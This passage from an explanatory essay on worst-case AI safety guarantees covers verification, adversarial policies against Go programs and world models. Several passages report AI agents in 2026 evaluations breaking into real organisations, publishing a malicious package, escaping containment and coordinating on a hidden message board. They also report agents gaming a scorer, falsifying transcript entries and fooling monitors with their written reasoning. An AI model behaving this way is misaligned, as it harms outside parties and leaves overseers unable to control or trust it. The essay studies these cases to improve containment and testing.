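When the sensors detect the obstacle, the left side of the inequality is at least 20 and the right side is 15. Both sides shrink by v metres per second during the half-second delay and while the vehicle brakes at rate a. Harder braking makes the right side shrink faster, so the inequality stays true until the vehicle stops, and the gap never closes. On a wet road the right side starts at 25, so the inequality is false from the beginning.

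This argument covers every braking strength of 5 m/s² or more without simulating any of them. The invariant also includes states that never arise, such as a vehicle at 15 m/s with an obstacle 60 m away.

The proof depends heavily on what the engineer put into D. If the obstacle is another vehicle approaching at 10 m/s, it covers 25 m during the 2.5 seconds that the delivery vehicle needs to stop, so the sensors would have to detect it 40 m away. The proof also assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle at 20 m. If a neural network does the detecting, somebody has to establish that separately, which may be much harder than the braking calculation.

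*Science of Safe AI* reports that control engineers traditionally define safety as keeping a system within a set of safe states under nominal conditions. This is difficult to prove for systems that use learned controllers or vision systems. The workshop's participants also wanted control systems to cope with events that nobody specified in advance, which a guarantee over a fixed D cannot cover.

### Retraining changes the range

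The policy appears in every round of the calculation, so a new policy has a new reachable set. Suppose an update makes the delivery vehicle drive at 12 m/s to save time. Its stopping distance on a dry road becomes 6 + 14.4 = 20.4 m, just beyond the range of its sensors. The claim "never hits a stationary obstacle in any reachable situation" now covers different situations and is false, even though its wording hasn't changed.

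The change can be harder to notice in an office. If a new version of the invoice assistant starts emailing suppliers to confirm their bank details, it will receive replies that the old version never got, some from thieves who have taken over a supplier's mailbox. Test cases the firm collected from the old version will not include such replies.

People also respond to what a system does. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of an autonomous vehicle that has driven a million test miles without needing its test driver. If human drivers get used to autonomous vehicles and become more aggressive around them, the safety estimate from those miles may no longer hold.

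A guarantee can still hold after retraining if the engineer calculates the reachable set for every action the hardware permits, rather than for one policy. If a separate limiter caps the speed at 10 m/s and applies the brakes itself, the learned part can choose any route without affecting the braking proof. The payment program gives the same protection from the language model's choices. But the larger range may include dangerous situations that the actual policy would have avoided, so the engineer may fail to prove that a safe system is safe.

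### Operating domains in automated driving

A guarantee for the delivery vehicle has to either exclude wet roads or require the vehicle to slow down on them. At 8 m/s, the vehicle can stop within 16.8 m even on a wet road.

The automated driving industry writes such limits down as an *operating domain*, which its standards call an operational design domain. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term for the conditions in which a driving system is meant to function, such as weather, geography, time of day and road type. ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a common vocabulary for describing these conditions and sorts them into scenery (such as junctions and road surfaces), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic and the vehicle's own speed).

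For the delivery vehicle, the domain might be limited to named streets, a top speed of 10 m/s, stationary obstacles and a road surface that allows braking of at least 5 m/s². Specifying the braking figure is better than writing "dry", because the proof uses the figure and a dry road covered in gravel may not allow that much braking.

Someone also has to decide how the vehicle will detect that it is leaving the domain. Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check the assumptions while the vehicle drives and start a backup action before an assumption fails. Suppose the vehicle is 10 m from a wet patch when an obstacle appears 20 m ahead, in the wet. It travels 5 m before the brakes act, 5 m braking on the dry surface and 10 m braking on the wet one, so it stops exactly at the obstacle. If it were any closer to the wet patch and still at full speed, it couldn't stop within 20 m. A monitor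 that measures grip under the wheels would therefore detect the problem too late. The monitor needs to detect the wet patch from further away, and the firm has to defend a claim about how reliably it does so.

The fallback action has to be safe from every state in which the monitor might trigger it. At SAE level 3, a human driver must take over when the system issues a request. At level 4, the system must bring the vehicle to a "minimal risk condition", for instance by stopping at the roadside. Dalrymple and colleagues want a trustworthy backup system that has fewer safety requirements, makes weaker assumptions about the road, and keeps working outside the normal domain.

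### Aircraft advice and aircraft encounters

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks show how a proof about inputs can differ from a proof about reachable situations. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues examined 45 prototype networks of 300 ReLU units each. They stated most of their properties over a range of values for each input. Under one property, the network must not advise that the drone is clear of conflict when the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Their program, Reluplex, proved many such properties and found counterexamples to some others.

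Each of these results concerns the network's advice at a single moment. Two aircraft can collide even if every piece of advice they receive satisfies the listed properties. Ruling out a collision requires combining the networks with a model of how aircraft fly and calculating which states the aircraft can reach.

In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed the early prototype networks by working backwards from collisions to find the states that could lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, aircraft that follow advice instantly and an intruder that only flies straight, all of which favoured the system. They still found encounters that end in a collision.

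That result is consistent with the earlier proofs, but anyone who wants to know whether aircraft will collide needs an answer about whole encounters.

### What an opponent can force in Go

The rules of the board game Go fix exactly what can happen next. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, and a group of stones comes off the board when it has no empty point next to it. Each point can be empty, black or white, so there are 3^361, or about 1.7 × 10^172, patterns. Only about 1.2% of these are legal positions, in which every group has an empty point next to it.

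The set of positions that an opponent can force against a particular program is much smaller, because the program chooses every second move. In a 200-move game with roughly 250 choices per move, two players could produce about 10^480 sequences of moves. If the program always answers the same position in the same way, its opponent can produce only about 10^240. The opponent's moves are the disturbances D, and the calculation starts from the empty board.

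Limiting the range to situations a bounded system can reach excludes nearly all situations, but failures still occur in some of those that remain. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents that won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than people. These opponents lose to amateurs, but they beat KataGo by getting it to build a group that loops back on itself, which they capture after KataGo fails to detect the threat. Wang and colleagues note that the opponents can only place stones or pass, like any other player, so every losing position arises through legal play. The method still won more often than not when KataGo searched 10 million nodes per move, and human experts learned to win with it unaided.

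David Wu, who created KataGo, explains the weakness in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Players use a rule of thumb to judge whether a group has enough secure space to survive. The rule works for ordinary groups but fails for some that form a loop. Such groups are very rare in the games that KataGo plays against itself, so the network misjudges them by applying the ordinary pattern. People can be fooled as well, but they usually understand once somebody explains the exception.

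### Attempts to repair the programs

No Go program can guarantee that it will never lose, because the usual scoring allows no draws and perfect play therefore wins for one colour. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) instead asked whether a program could avoid losing through blunders that a person would not make, and whether beating it would take a lot of computing power. They tested three repairs against newly trained opponents, which could query the program's network but not see its weights. They measured search in visits, the number of positions the program examines per move. KataGo becomes superhuman at about 64 visits.

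| Repair | New opponent's win rate | Program's search |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on hand-written looped positions (December 2023 network) | 65% | 4,096 visits |
| The same with positions from newer attacks added (May 2024 network) | 56% | 65,536 visits |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 42% | 65,536 visits |
| A vision transformer in place of the usual convolutional network | 78% | 65,536 visits |

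KataGo's developers began the first repair in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from looped positions, a share they later raised to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting networks defended well against the original opponent. FAR.AI reports in *Beyond the Board*, its summary of the work, that the new opponent's win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues found another weakness in that network. An opponent could get it to give away two stones, then use the rule against repeating earlier positions to stop it from recapturing. This "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, and training it took 6% of the computation used to train the network.

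After the nine rounds of retraining, the program beat all the earlier opponents it had trained against, but a final opponent still won 42% of games using 26% as much computation as the defence. Another opponent, trained without access to the earlier rounds, won 81% at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defence's computation. It won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the repair did make the program harder to beat when it searched more. The amount of search is part of the policy, so a guarantee for such a program would have to state it.

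The vision transformer also lost, even though it can relate distant parts of the board directly. It was used to test whether the weakness arose because convolutional networks process a board section by section, which might make large loops difficult to recognise. At 512 visits, the transformer lost 2.5% of its games even to the original opponent, which had never trained against it.

These results fit how retraining changes the reachable set. The opponent can no longer force the old losing positions, but the new program has its own, and a new opponent can search for them. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any *fixed* attack took little computation. They think training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually be a sufficient defense, but in their experiment finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

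Another suggestion is to train with a varied population of opponents. Experiments with another two-player game in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) partly support this idea. Policies trained this way were generally harder to exploit than one trained without an opponent, but an opponent trained specifically against each policy eventually won more than half its games. Results against ordinary opponents are a poor guide to this kind of weakness. In a card game studied in *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points against a learner trained to beat each one, though that comparison used only one training run for each defence.

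### Go programs in 2026

The attacks published in 2024 do not show how vulnerable KataGo is now. According to its training log, KataGo's first official transformer models were released in July 2026 and have been used for self-play since late August. They are described there as stronger and more efficient, but the entries up to mid-September contain no mention of tests against trained opponents. Because a transformer lost in 2024, the new design alone is weak evidence that the vulnerability has been fixed. Wu says that KataGo now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the looped positions it used to get wrong, but regards the underlying problem as unsolved because there are too many combinations of unusual details to cover with examples.

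KataGo also lost a match in July 2026 to Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, who had a two-stone head start. Shin lost the first game and won the next two (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). He does not seem to have used the looped-group trick, so the match measured ordinary strength rather than resistance to trained opponents.

An exact calculation would settle the matter, but the full board is far too large for one. Wu believes that the largest boards anyone has completely solved are 5×5 or possibly 5×6, and that even 7×7 is probably beyond current computers. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) studies programs for Connect Four and Chomp, games small enough for a computer to determine the correct moves exactly. Strong programs still strayed from the exact sequences of moves that perfect play requires, and training on the known answers substantially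 reduced the errors. Nobody has such answers for full-sized Go, so Tseng and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs. Their results are in effect evidence about the positions an attacker can construct, rather than a guarantee about all reachable positions.

### Guarantees that cover a model of the world

Outside games, someone has to supply the rules for which state can follow which. In Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for *guaranteed safe AI*, these rules come from a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then either proves that the system meets the specification according to the model or bounds the probability that it fails to, so the guarantee covers every situation the model allows.

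They require the model to cover all potential future effects that matter to the specification, and to err on the side of including too much where feasible. It can leave out the rest. For example, a model for the braking proof has to include the condition of the road but can omit the colour of the obstacle.

They consider methods for building such models that range from trained simulators that nobody can inspect to models that engineers prove consistent with the laws of physics. The most extreme option uses no world model and requires the specification to hold in every possible world. They suggest that engineers might manage this for a system's sensors but not for its dealings with society. Even a perfect model of physics would leave gaps, because whether a molecule is toxic to people also depends on facts about human cells.

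People are particularly difficult to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and easy to interpret, so they suggest listing a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. No one then has to predict what a person will do, but the guarantee depends on which behaviours are listed. If the delivery vehicle's model leaves out pedestrians stepping out from behind parked vans, the proof is easy but relies on a false model. If the model includes somebody stepping out 5 m ahead and standing still, the vehicle can pass a van at no more than 5 m/s, even on a dry road.

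The obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model accurately enough, which would make the guarantee worthless however good the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a system that is proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least

> (1 − ε)^n

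With ε at one in 10,000, this is about 99% for 100 steps but only 37% for 10,000. The calculation makes the risk explicit, but it turns a worst-case guarantee into a probabilistic one, and somebody still has to justify the value of ε.

They also argue, less convincingly, that an AI system that can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans must be operating in a world predictable enough to model. A planner has to predict the results of one course of action well enough for it to succeed, and can correct mistakes along the way, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might happen. The planner's knowledge may also be stored in a network that no auditor can read.

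Dalrymple and colleagues' most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on some beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. A firm that tests its assistant on last year's emails also makes assumptions about next year's, usually without writing them down. But this does not show that anyone can build an adequate model for a given task. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that where no adequate model is possible, it is presumably impossible in general to ensure that the system meets the specification.

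They advise monitoring the model's predictions during use and switching to a backup when the predictions start to fail. They also suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or move to a safe mode. A shorter period leaves fewer steps to verify and less time for the world to diverge from the model. For the delivery vehicle, a firm could measure the brakes and the road surface before each renewal. It would be much harder to measure what suppliers, employees and thieves might do to an invoice assistant over the same period.

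## Defining reachable situations for open-ended agents

Suppose the firm gives its invoice assistant a web browser, a folder for notes and permission to run small programs, then asks it to settle a year of disputed bills. To calculate which situations the assistant can reach, an engineer needs the starting states, a rule that gives the next state, and a list of disturbances. For the braking vehicle, these took a few lines. For the assistant, the starting state includes every web page it might open, the rule has to predict how a supplier will react to an awkward email, and the disturbances include anything anyone might write to the firm or post online.

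If an engineer can't list the disturbances and lets D contain every possible text, the assistant can receive any text at its first step, so the guarantee still has to cover every input. If D contains only the disturbances the engineer thinks of, the calculation leaves out the others, and its result may be false.

Tools and memory make reachable situations harder to define. A vehicle can only ever steer, brake and accelerate, but an assistant that can run programs can install one that phones suppliers, after which its actions have effects the engineer never modelled. A note it writes in March can also change what it does in October, so the engineer can't work out its state from any fixed number of recent steps.

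Other people and other agents respond to what the assistant does. In Großmann's example from predictive policing, software sends more police to an area, the police observe more crime there, and the software uses these observations to send still more police. The loop can escalate even if the police record crime accurately wherever they go. Similarly, if the assistant settles disputes fastest with the suppliers who complain most, suppliers will learn to complain, and the firm's new emails will no longer resemble its old ones. The order in which agents interact can also affect the outcome, and ten agents can take turns in more than 3.6 million orders. Großmann cites experiments by Bajaj and colleagues in which changing the order substantially altered AI agents' collective decisions, although the models and prompts stayed the same.

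Permissions also change after release. The firm may have tested an assistant that could only read supplier records. Then the bookkeeper goes on leave, and an administrator lets the assistant edit those records. The model is the same, but when it checks the account number on an invoice against the supplier's record, the number in the record may now be one that it copied from a forged email.

### Test networks that turned out to be open

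Several incidents that came to light between July and September 2026 suggest that the reachable set is hard to describe even in a safety test, where it ought to be easiest because the developer builds the whole environment.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. A longer alignment assessment, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth incident. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve hidden text. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. The machines did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environment.

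The tests were designed on the assumption that the model could encounter only situations that arise on a closed network of invented companies. No attack on that network could harm anyone, so safety did not depend on the model holding back. Anthropic had also left off the safeguards that block cyberattacks in its released models, as is standard in such tests. The misconfiguration made the rest of the internet reachable as well.

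| Model | How it came to attack real systems | What it did there |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It failed to find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted a user's account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It read that someone at the fictional company would install a Python package that did not exist yet, and published a malicious one under that name | Collected login details from one of the 15 real systems that installed the package, and used them to enter a security company's database |
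| An internal research model | It could not reach its target, so it scanned about 9,000 others | Broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target and could not abort the task | Gained control of an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information |

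Opus 4.6 ended up in a situation that nobody had designed. It had given its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. It then tried to abort, but a second misconfiguration stopped the command from working, and it tried to give up seven more times. The fallback action that the designers had provided failed when it was needed.

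One run can also change the starting state of the next. While inside the real company's system, Opus 4.7 found accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them.

### What Claude Mythos 5 had to go on

The prompt would have been the same if the network had been closed, so Mythos 5 could not have known at first that the network was open. But it then took nearly 1,900 actions, and many of them had results that a simulation would not have produced.

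Anthropic showed each of these results, without the rest of the history, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of them probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly written this in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions. When it encountered protection against automated sign-ups on PyPI, the public Python package repository, it wrote that this looked like the real internet, but one step later it concluded that it was probably in a simulation.

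Signs that the internet was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. Anthropic added these signs to replays of the incident, which started from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The model wrote that its target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%, much the same as before. When the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of replays.

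The model's behaviour also depended on how recently it had read an instruction. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder to stay within the named systems was the last thing in its context, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. Testing only the first case would overestimate how often the model stops in the second, even though both contexts contain the same instruction. In runs of 10 to 34 hours, the instruction could appear at many different points.

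Anthropic suspects that training may have contributed to this. Many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes it is in one whenever it is unsure will usually be right. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts, such as paying with a colleague's card, on the grounds that nothing was real. The payments were simulated, so nobody lost any money. Christiano had already argued in his 2016 post on learning with catastrophes that a developer can let a system fail in training because the failures are harmless, but that they stop being harmless if the system can leave the simulation.

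In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs so confidently from what Claude wrote. Both accounts matter when judging a guarantee. A closed network would have prevented the harm, so the stated range of situations was wrong. The models also behaved badly in situations outside that range. Nobody had found this out beforehand because Anthropic had never tested them on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within its scope.

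Anthropic has since built such a test. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Whenever the newer models did so, they had first written that the environment was a simulation, and this time they were right. The test therefore can't show how often they would do the same on the real internet.

### Agents that were supposed to be alone

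According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Britain's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access during a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. Because the model could reach the live internet from the start, preventing harm depended much more on its behaviour than it would have in a test that assumed a closed network.

OpenAI's tests in July used ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. OpenAI (2026) states that the test environment gave the models no direct internet access. The models got out by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory, the software from which they installed packages, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

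OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had used Artifactory to set up a message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognised that it was outside their task. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

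A third assumption was that every task had a solution. Some of the weaknesses in the benchmark could not be exploited, and the agents that started looking for ways to cheat were usually the ones given these tasks. They soon worked out how to generate the correct answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they got them. The attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked.

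Isolating agents from one another greatly reduces the size of the reachable set. Suppose each agent can be in one of ten states that matter for safety. If 1,200 identical agents can't affect one another, checking those ten states is enough for all of them. If they can communicate, the group can be in up to 10^1,200 combinations of states, and some of these may be dangerous even though no agent in them looks dangerous alone. Testing a single agent would not have revealed what happened on the message board, where some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that gathered information for the others, and the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached by itself.

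### Widening the distribution

If nobody can describe the reachable set, testers might at least use a wider variety of inputs than they expect in deployment. They would do this to allow for *distributional shift*, a difference between the inputs a developer trained or tested a system on and those it receives in use. For a worst-case guarantee, the range of inputs in use matters because a single new kind can make the guarantee false, however rarely it occurs.

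In an appendix to its work on rare failures, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers adding random noise to the training inputs. With enough noise, the distribution becomes uniform and gives every possible input some chance of appearing, including every one on which the system fails. But the chance may be absurdly small. Suppose testers take genuine emails and replace each token, with probability 10%, by one drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The chance that this puts 20 particular new tokens in 20 particular places is

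> (0.1 / 50,000)^20 ≈ 10^−114

Training can also greatly reduce the total probability of failure without fixing the failures that matter. For example, an assistant might fail on one convincing forgery, which has a probability of 10^−114 under this distribution, and on gibberish inputs with a total probability of one in a million. Removing every gibberish failure would reduce the total by a factor of 10^108, but the assistant would still fail on the forgery. ARC acknowledges that inputs found this way may be highly unrealistic, but thinks making a system safer on random inputs might still make it somewhat safer in practice.

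Testers can get more realistic inputs by having another AI system modify genuine ones or write new ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a scheme in which the distribution and the system train against each other:

> choose D to maximise Pr[ π fails on x, when x is drawn from D ], while training π to minimise it

If D is unrestricted, the best choice is to put all the probability on the input where π is most likely to fail. The scheme then requires safety on every possible input, which the developer was trying to avoid. In practice, the program that generates the inputs restricts D, so the developer has to explain why those inputs include the ones that matter. A program that only generated new companies and passwords for Claude's exercises would have missed the 2026 incidents, which required a false statement in the prompt and an internet connection.

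Most of ARC's recent work addresses a different part of the scheme: how to estimate the probability of failure once someone has chosen D. As with the detector that looks for 20 features at once, ARC wants to work from the network's structure instead of waiting for a failure to appear in a sample. It hopes to show that, given a suitable explanation of how a network works, an algorithm can always estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling does in the same time.

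ARC states this conjecture for inputs made of uniformly random bits. Emails don't look like random bits, but a second network could turn random bits into realistic emails. How often the assistant fails on this generator's emails would then be a purely mathematical question. But the generator must learn from real emails, so explaining the assistant's behaviour also requires explaining the generator's, which depends on that real data. The generator's emails may also differ from next year's real ones. If the firm trained the generator before buying its Portuguese subsidiary, even an exact failure rate on the generator's emails would be little help in predicting how often the assistant fails on emails in Portuguese.

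### Knowing as much as the system knows

A wider distribution helps least against a system that is waiting for a particular opportunity, like the hypothetical one that expects somebody to solve a cryptographic puzzle. ARC adds that the system might instead rely on a prediction about society that its testers could not have made. Any distribution the testers choose may leave out the input the system is waiting for.

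ARC's proposed answer is to understand the input distribution "as well as the AI system" does. This may be possible in principle because training put the knowledge into the system. A process that uses about as much compute as training can therefore find it, and a second process running alongside training might find the same facts in a form that an estimator can use.

By 2026 ARC had a more definite version of this aim. It now hopes to explain everything a network computes, and to accept without explanation only regularities in the data, such as that "Obama" usually follows "Barack". For a system that uses tools, these would include facts about its surroundings, such as that a calculator gives correct answers. ARC would look for whatever facts help to predict the system's loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Since the system learned by reducing that loss, ARC expects these facts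 to include at least everything the system could have learned about its environment. This is still a plan, and ARC is focusing first on networks whose surroundings are purely computational.

Even a complete success would leave out some reachable situations, because the standard is based on what the system knows, and a system can do harm in a situation it did not foresee. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, although Anthropic found weak signs that it was less certain internally than it wrote. A forecast no better than its own might have given little probability to its being on the real internet, where the harm happened. The standard makes sense for ARC's main concern, systems that deliberately wait for an opportunity, because a system can't plan for an input it doesn't expect. It gives much less protection against accidents and recklessness.

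An agent with a browser also keeps learning after training. For example, it may read that somebody has solved the puzzle. An estimate made during training could account for the agent reading the news, but not for what the news will be.

### Inputs on which going rogue is an option

Joe Carlsmith narrows the range by what the system could do, not by how likely the input is. He defines *dangerous inputs* as contexts in which an AI system has a real option of successful rogue behaviour, such as escaping its developer's control. On all other inputs, a bad choice can't cause that kind of disaster, so developers can test the system, see it fail and try again. The hard part is making good behaviour on inputs that are safe to test carry over to dangerous ones, where one mistake may be irreversible.

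Carlsmith points out that the system needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet, not on every one imaginable. People trust friends on a similar basis. Carlsmith is confident that his best friend would not commit murder if given the chance, though the friend has never had one. Safe behavior on the first set of dangerous inputs is also evidence that the method works. But each new set brings a new risk and leaves no room for error. For example, a firm that has safely let its assistant pay bills up to $1,000 still takes a new risk when it raises the limit to $1 million.

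This helps decide where to focus effort. If the assistant has no access to money, the guarantee doesn't need to cover what it would do with a forged invoice. For a more general agent, though, someone has to say which inputs are dangerous, and that depends on the whole situation, including facts the input may not contain. Claude's prompts, for example, would have read the same with the network cable unplugged.

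Which situations are reachable also depends on how capable the system is. Carlsmith expects fewer inputs to be safe to test as capability grows, because a stronger system has dangerous options in more places. A system that is good enough at hacking might be dangerous to run behind most available computer security. In an early example, OpenAI's agents found an unknown vulnerability in the software meant to contain them. A weaker model could have done the same exercise in the same environment without endangering Hugging Face.

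Using this range is therefore circular. Developers test models before release because they don't yet know what the models can do, as Anthropic remarked in July, but they need to know what a model can do before they can tell which tests are safe. The practical solution is to assume that a new model can do somewhat more than the last one and contain it accordingly. Developers have to guess how much more, but they can choose to guess high.

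Developers cannot test a system on some relevant inputs at all. Carlsmith mentions situations where somebody has factored RSA-2048, as well as tasks that take many months. No developer can run enough year-long tests of an invoice assistant to train on the results.

### Taking tools and permissions away

Developers can also restrict an agent until someone can describe the situations it can reach. Suppose the firm takes away the assistant's browser and its ability to run programs, and leaves it three actions: submit an invoice to the payment program, hold it, or send the bookkeeper a fixed form with a box to tick. The emails it reads can still contain anything, but the firm no longer needs to list them, because the assistant can only take those three actions and an engineer can work out how each one affects the ledger.

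The description stays short only if the actions have simple effects. If the assistant may write to the bookkeeper in its own words, it can affect the ledger through anything the bookkeeper might do after reading the message. For example, it could persuade the bookkeeper to sign an approval for a forged bill, and the payment program would then release the money, as it was designed to do.

Limits of this kind have an advantage when there are many agents. Großmann argues that alignment doesn't compose, meaning that individually aligned agents may still behave badly together, so someone has to establish alignment again for the group. A limit outside the agents can avoid this problem. If the bank accepts payments only from the payment program, 1,200 assistants on a secret message board still can't release a payment without a signed approval, unless they break the program or obtain a signing key.

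AI assistants might well obtain a firm's signing key. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a test in which an internal OpenAI model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. The firm has to keep its key where no assistant can read it, which means keeping it out of other assistants' log files and temporary folders too.

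The 2026 incidents suggest some rules for this approach, one of which is to describe a permission by everything it technically allows. OpenAI's agents had only the minimal permissions they needed to install packages, but these also let them create directories in Artifactory's cache, and they wrote messages to each other as directory names. According to Wijk and colleagues, Artifactory isn't explicitly designed to keep its users from communicating. Describing the permission only by its purpose, as "may install packages", would have missed reachable situations in which the agents communicated this way.

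Another way to find out which situations an agent can reach is to test the limits from inside its environment. Anthropic thinks checking every path to the internet before the exercises began would have helped reveal the misconfiguration. Such a check takes little time compared with a 34-hour run and is much easier than predicting what a model will do once it is online. It might have prevented the Claude incidents, but it would not have contained OpenAI's agents, because it can't detect a vulnerability that nobody knows about.

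A filter that judges each action separately is harder to reason about than a fixed limit. Anthropic tested how the classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code, its programming tool, would have handled three of the incidents. The classifier would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic believes these denials would have prevented the harm in the first two cases, partly because three in a row trigger a question to the user. But an engineer calculating a reachable set has to include every action the filter might allow, and there is no list of those either.

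Restricting an agent also makes it less useful. An assistant with three actions can't look up a supplier's new address or settle a dispute by email, and the firm may have bought it for those jobs. A safety-testing environment without internet access is less realistic, so it may give a worse idea of what a model would do in the world. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That is a reason to want good behaviour from the model as well. It is a weaker objection to restricting an invoice assistant, whose job doesn't require skill at breaking into computers.

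### Renewing the claim as use changes

Großmann concludes that general guarantees are unavailable for open-ended deployment, though narrow, well-specified aims may be achievable under restricted conditions. The computational theorems behind this conclusion do not rule out a proof about one particular agent, but changes in the agent's surroundings, some of which the agent causes, are a harder obstacle. Großmann therefore recommends continuous monitoring and repeated reassessment instead of one-time certification.

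The firm could let its claim about the invoice assistant expire whenever something the claim depends on changes, such as when the assistant gets a new model version, a new tool or a wider permission, or when another agent becomes able to write to the same folders. This is more useful than a fixed expiry date because the firm decides on most of these changes itself and has a record of them. It has no such record of how suppliers and thieves behave, so it has to watch for unexpected behaviour from them.

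Monitoring would have to be frequent. OpenAI's agents set up their main message board on the evening of 8 July and began the attack on Hugging Face on 11 July. Mythos 5's package was online for less than an hour, and 15 systems installed it in that time. A quarterly review would have come far too late for either. Anthropic now uses monitors that halt a test or training run as soon as a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

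A monitor like this should check the assumption directly instead of relying on the agent's account of it. When Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's written reasoning that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The record of actions isn't always reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts by making it look as if they had run a different command.

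Somebody also has to act on what the monitoring finds. Axios reports that OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the breach, and that its later investigation found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour involved. Anthropic had no such warning about the run in which Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organisation's machine. The run took place in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August, after its first search of 141,006 runs had missed it. During those seven months, Anthropic could have renewed every week, in good faith, a false claim that its test environments were closed.

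## Whether failures on inputs that could never occur should count

If a guarantee covers anything less than every possible input, a tester will eventually find an input outside its range on which the system misbehaves. Suppose a tester emails the invoice assistant that everyone at the firm has died, that the bank will close the account at midnight and that nobody will read the ledger again. In response, the assistant opens its own account and moves the firm's whole balance into it. No firm will ever be in this position, so it isn't obvious that the failure counts against a guarantee covering only situations that can arise.

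One view is that a failure on an input that could never occur doesn't count, because nobody will lose money from it. Training the failure away may also make the assistant less useful. An ideal policy could refuse outlandish emails without becoming less useful, but real training is less precise and may teach the assistant to hold any invoice that mentions a death or a deadline, including genuine ones.

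The opposing view is that the theft shows how the assistant decides. If it leaves the money alone only because a bookkeeper will check the ledger, it may also steal over a long bank holiday, when nobody will check for four days. The impossible email is then an easy way to discover a rule that the assistant also applies to possible emails.

Both views are reasonable. Which one is right about a given failure depends on whether the process that caused it plays any part in the assistant's ordinary work.

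### Christiano's argument about practised machinery

Christiano's 2018 post on worst-case guarantees gives a reason to expect that it does, at least for malign failures, in which a system applies its intelligence to a bad end. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training makes a model intelligent only by improving its performance on the training data.
2. A part of the model that never does anything on that data gets no such improvement, so it can't be intelligent.
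3. A malign failure requires intelligence.
4. A malign failure must therefore use parts of the model that also run during training, under conditions that make them behave badly.

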